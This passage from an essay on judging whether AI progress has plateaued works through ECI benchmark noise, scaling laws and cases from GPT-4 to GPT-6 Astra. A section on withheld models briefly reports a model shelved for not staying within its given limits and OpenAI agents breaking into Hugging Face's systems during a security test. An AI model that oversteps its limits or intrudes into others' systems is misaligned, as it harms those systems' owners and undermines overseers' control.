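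Today's models run on hardware that developers may have ordered two years ago. A fall in spending might therefore not affect capability for a year or more, and a slowdown today might come from a gap in orders that has since closed.

### Compare results with what scaling laws predicted

People often judge a new model against their hopes, which may have little to do with the scaling laws. Suppose a model scores 8 points more than its predecessor on the ECI. If its developer used ten times the compute, the gain is just over half the usual 15 points. If it used only three times the compute, the expected gain was about 7 points, and the model did slightly better.

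Developers can run this test precisely because they can measure prediction error on their own models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting a scaling law to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes the prediction as highly accurate. If the prediction had been far off, either the training run had a fault or the scaling law no longer held.

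Outsiders rarely know a leading model's compute, data or error, so the test is much weaker for them. They can compare benchmark scores with the average slope of past models, but no theory explains that slope. Even if a model's error matches the scaling law exactly, further progress isn't guaranteed, because the next improvement may cost more than anyone will pay.

### Ask whether money or engineering can remove the limit

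Some limits are permanent, such as the size of an atom. Developers can remove others by buying more chips or redesigning the memory beside them. Many limits on AI fall between these two kinds.

The supply of text is one possible limit on scaling. Developers can stretch it, but Stanford HAI's index finds that synthetic data, which models generate, still does not replace real data in pretraining.

Public opposition can also slow the construction of data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A developer can't simply pay to overturn such a vote, but it can build elsewhere, and a later vote can reverse the decision. These rejections probably delay construction and raise costs at the sites developers would otherwise have chosen.

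A limit that money could remove may still last if nobody thinks removing it is worth the cost, as with the air speed record. An observer therefore has to ask whether anyone will have a reason to pay for further progress.

### Look for a new source of progress that is still steep

When gains from an old method level off, a new method can produce further gains, as reasoning models did in late 2024. If observers know what share of the budget the new method uses, they can estimate how long its growth can stay cheap.

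If a method takes up 1% of a developer's training compute, scaling it up 50-fold raises total compute by only about half. If the method already takes up 50%, the same 50-fold increase multiplies total compute by about 25. Reinforcement learning was close to the 1% case in 2024.

A method may stop working long before it becomes expensive, so having room to scale it up doesn't guarantee better results. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that progress has plateaued because outsiders can't name a successor to the current method. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a developer may keep a promising method secret for a year, or researchers may not have found the next one yet.

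### Wait until the change exceeds the noise

Even a sharp slowdown takes time to detect. At 15 points a year, the frontier ECI (the best score any model has reached) rises 1.25 points a month. If that rate halves, the score falls another 0.625 points behind the old trend each month. If scores scatter around the trend by about 1.5 points, and an observer wants a gap of twice that, or 3 points, before calling the change real, detection takes 3 / 0.625 = 4.8 months.

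| New rate (points a year) | Gap per month | Months until the gap reaches 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 7.5 | 0.625 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

The 1.5-point scatter is an assumption, and the waiting time is proportional to it. If scores scattered by 3 points, an observer would need almost ten months to detect a halving.

Five months is also close to the minimum because the frontier rises only when someone releases a better model. If a record-breaking model appears every four months and adds five points, the frontier falls nearly five points behind its trend just before each release, and an observer who checked then would mistake that gap for a slowdown. It is fairer to compare new leading models at their release, but five months may include only one or two of them.

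A false alarm also becomes more likely as more scores come in. If the scatter around the trend follows a normal distribution, a single score falls at least two standard deviations below the trend about 2% of the time. Over 20 independent scores, the chance of at least one such miss is about 37%. With so many people watching for the end of AI progress, someone will nearly always have a disappointing result to cite. Requiring two low scores in a row removes most of these false alarms, but it also takes longer to detect a real plateau.

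Waiting can establish that progress has slowed. It can't reveal whether the slowdown will last, as the history of the ECI itself demonstrates.

### A real plateau in processor speed

The tests are useful only if they can detect a plateau, so it helps to try them on something that did flatten, such as processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Leading desktop processors ran at about 30 megahertz in 1990 and passed 3 gigahertz in November 2002, a hundredfold gain. More than twenty years later, the fastest reach about 6 gigahertz.

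Clock speed, unlike a percentage score, has no built-in maximum. Spending on chip design kept growing while clock speeds stalled, so the return on that spending had fallen. Speeds stalled because Dennard scaling ended, after which faster switching produced more heat than a chip could shed. No new transistor restored the earlier growth. An engineer who ran these checks in 2006 could have correctly identified the plateau without waiting for twenty years of data.

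An engineer who saw clock speed plateau and predicted the end of progress in computing power would have been wrong, because designers turned to many cores working at once. The tests apply only to the measure being tested, and the plateau in clock speed mattered much less than most engineers would have guessed in 2003.

### The flat year after GPT-4

Epoch AI created its index after 2023 but has since scored the models of that time. The table gives the best score at five dates, though scores differ slightly between editions of the index. The first score belongs to GPT-4, the third to o1, the fourth to GPT-5 and the last to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

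| Date | Frontier ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.2 |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 19 |
| August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The frontier gained only 1.1 points in the 11 months after GPT-4. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have gained about 7 points in those 11 months. The shortfall of about 6 points was four times the assumed scatter. Someone tracking the index could have detected the slowdown within about five months.

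The detection would have been correct, but a forecast of a plateau would have been wrong, because the frontier gained nearly 16 points over the next ten months.

The best clue to whether progress had plateaued was whether the inputs to training had grown. By Nesov's account, the next large step in training systems after GPT-4's came only in 2024. Other developers spent much of 2023 catching up with GPT-4. That record gives little evidence that a much larger training run had produced disappointing results, because nobody had yet built the machines for one.

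Looking for a new source of progress would have worked less well. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024, so outsiders in 2023 couldn't measure how steeply reasoning could improve.

The same table provides a rough check on the assumed scatter of 1.5 points. The last four scores deviate from a straight line with a slope of 15 points a year by a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Four scores are far too few to estimate the scatter precisely, but they are consistent with the assumption.

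### Orion and the limits of pretraining

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as a successor to GPT-4. Employees who had tested it found a smaller improvement than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and no reliable gain on some tasks, including coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

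Many commentators inferred that AI itself had hit a wall. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall", and five weeks later the company announced o3, a reasoning model far stronger than o1 at mathematics and coding. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers that July because its improvements didn't justify the cost of running it.

The sceptics were right that pretraining a much larger model had brought too small a gain to justify its price. They were also right that more chips alone would not let each generation repeat the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leading developers did change course, and most of the next year's progress came from training models to reason.

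The evidence did not establish that a scaling law had broken. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, while GPT-4 had used far more than ten times the compute of GPT-3, so a smaller gain was to be expected. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's prediction error, so outsiders can't compare it with what the law predicts. The reports also relied on unnamed employees' impressions, which may have been accurate but were not measurements.

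The setback in pretraining doesn't look permanent either. The main obstacle was the cost of running such a large model on 2024 hardware, and developers apparently returned to larger models once racks with more memory arrived. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning are further, tentative evidence that the setback was temporary.

### GPT-5 and Gemini in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to widespread disappointment. A faulty system for choosing between its fast and slow modes made it seem less capable on the first day, and many users missed the manner of the older GPT-4o. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, asked that month in an essay title, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

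The ECI gives that reaction some support. The frontier rose 7.3 points in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, while a trend of 15 points a year would have produced 10. The shortfall of 2.7 points is just under the 3-point threshold. But o1 was an unusually large jump, and measuring from a high point tends to make the next interval look slow. From February 2024 to GPT-5, the frontier rose 15.4 points a year, almost exactly on trend.

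Users were also comparing GPT-5 with o3, which they had been using since April, although its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had been spread over several releases. Training compute explains part of the remaining slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that autumn that GPT-5 had used less of it than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on reasoning and other later training. If so, GPT-5's results can't show that adding compute has stopped working.

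In late 2025, around the time of his essay on hardware, Tim Dettmers interpreted Google's Gemini as a sign of a plateau. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, drew the opposite conclusion from Gemini 3 that November. He wrote that the improvement over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen, and credited better pretraining for much of it. Vinyals had an interest in praising the model, but unlike Dettmers, he had access to its prediction error.

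One company's model is also a poor guide to the frontier, which moves whenever any developer improves on the best existing model. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months and slightly ahead of a 15-point trend. METR's time horizons grew several-fold in the months after Dettmers's essay. It is too early to judge his hardware forecast, but AI progress had not plateaued in late 2025.

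Progress resumed in all of these cases, which is a reason to distrust the next announcement of a plateau. But it doesn't prove that the next one will be wrong, because AI has had only a few years of rapid scaling and a lasting plateau can happen only once on any given measure.

### Withheld models and training pauses

Public results can flatten while developers keep improving their models in private, so an observer could mistake a decision to withhold a model for safety reasons for a technical limit. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. If a withheld model is five points better than the released one, the public frontier is four months behind the private one at the usual rate of improvement.

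Developers also slowed training itself in 2026. They paused it after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July.

- In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
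- Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

At 1.25 points a month, a complete two-week halt would reduce growth in the ECI by about 0.6 points, too little to notice. A three-month halt across every leading developer would reduce it by 3.75 points, enough to pass the threshold for a real slowdown. No halt on that scale has occurred, and a pause at one company affects the frontier less because competitors can overtake that company.

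A pause in large training runs looks different from a technical limit. Companies usually announce a pause, and they keep installing chips and running smaller experiments during it. When the large runs resume, capability should therefore improve at its old rate again and may partly catch up. If a developer resumed with more chips than before and its next models still improved slowly, the pause would no longer adequately explain the slowdown.

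Governments or companies could also hold AI back for many years. That would be a plateau in practice, but not one caused by an S-curve in chips.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

The most prominent recent claim about limits comes from *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026) lists the panel's 12 main findings in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. According to the first, scaling drove the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but "is running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and towards using more compute to answer each question.

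The panel describes a change in where progress comes from and does not forecast a plateau in capability. In its last finding, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that, if this pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising. Constantin's headline describes scaling as "running out of road", which is more dramatic than the panel's position.

The panel finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data, which is the better supported of the two constraints it identifies. This finding agrees with Stanford HAI's point about synthetic data and with Nesov's estimates of how much text the next training runs will need. It applies mainly to pretraining, since reinforcement learning depends more on good practice problems than on existing text.

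The other half of the argument is that compute for frontier models costs too much. But spending had not slowed by the third quarter of 2026, when Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditure of $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Some of that money goes to buildings and serving customers rather than training compute, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that cost has already stopped the growth.

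Future growth looks less secure. Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but they are already spending $230 billion a quarter, a rate of $920 billion a year. Another year of 118% growth would bring that to about $500 billion a quarter. The forecast therefore implies much slower growth, unless "well over $1 trillion" means nearly $2 trillion. Understanding AI also reports that four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in, which they could not do indefinitely, and that OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round after hoping for $30 billion.

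Whether the spending continues depends on revenue. The panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", while Understanding AI cites an estimate that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Revenue is growing faster than investment but is still well under half as large.

The panel expects raw scaling to give way to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One of its 12 members, Sara Hooker, has argued for some time that small models are overtaking large ones. Reasoning is already an established source of progress, but it is unclear how much more it can grow cheaply, because developers have not published the share of their budgets they spend on it. METR's latest results still show rapid gains, at least on tasks that a program can check.

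The panel's record gives some reason for caution about its outlook. According to Stanford HAI's notice, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), one topic of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, is why the field's insiders underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go. The new panel itself warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

The ECI can't yet confirm or rule out a very recent slowdown. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. By late November, a complete stop in progress would only just have become detectable, and a halving of the rate would not yet be detectable. The index can show at most that progress had not slowed by September.

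The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, for example because data or energy runs short. It treats steady or faster progress as plausible too. Data and energy are both inputs to training, so the first sign of a shortage would be slower growth in training compute or data, while each unit of compute would still improve models about as much as before.

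By a rough calculation, if electrical power for training stopped growing and only energy efficiency improved, compute would grow about 1.25-fold a year. On the ECI slope, that growth would add about 1.5 points a year, compared with about 10 from compute growth at its recent pace. Algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would add another 7, for a total of 8 or 9. Progress would then run at a little over half its present rate, and an observer would need about half a year to notice the slowdown. The total would be lower if researchers found fewer algorithms without new machines to test them on, but no one has yet measured how much lower.
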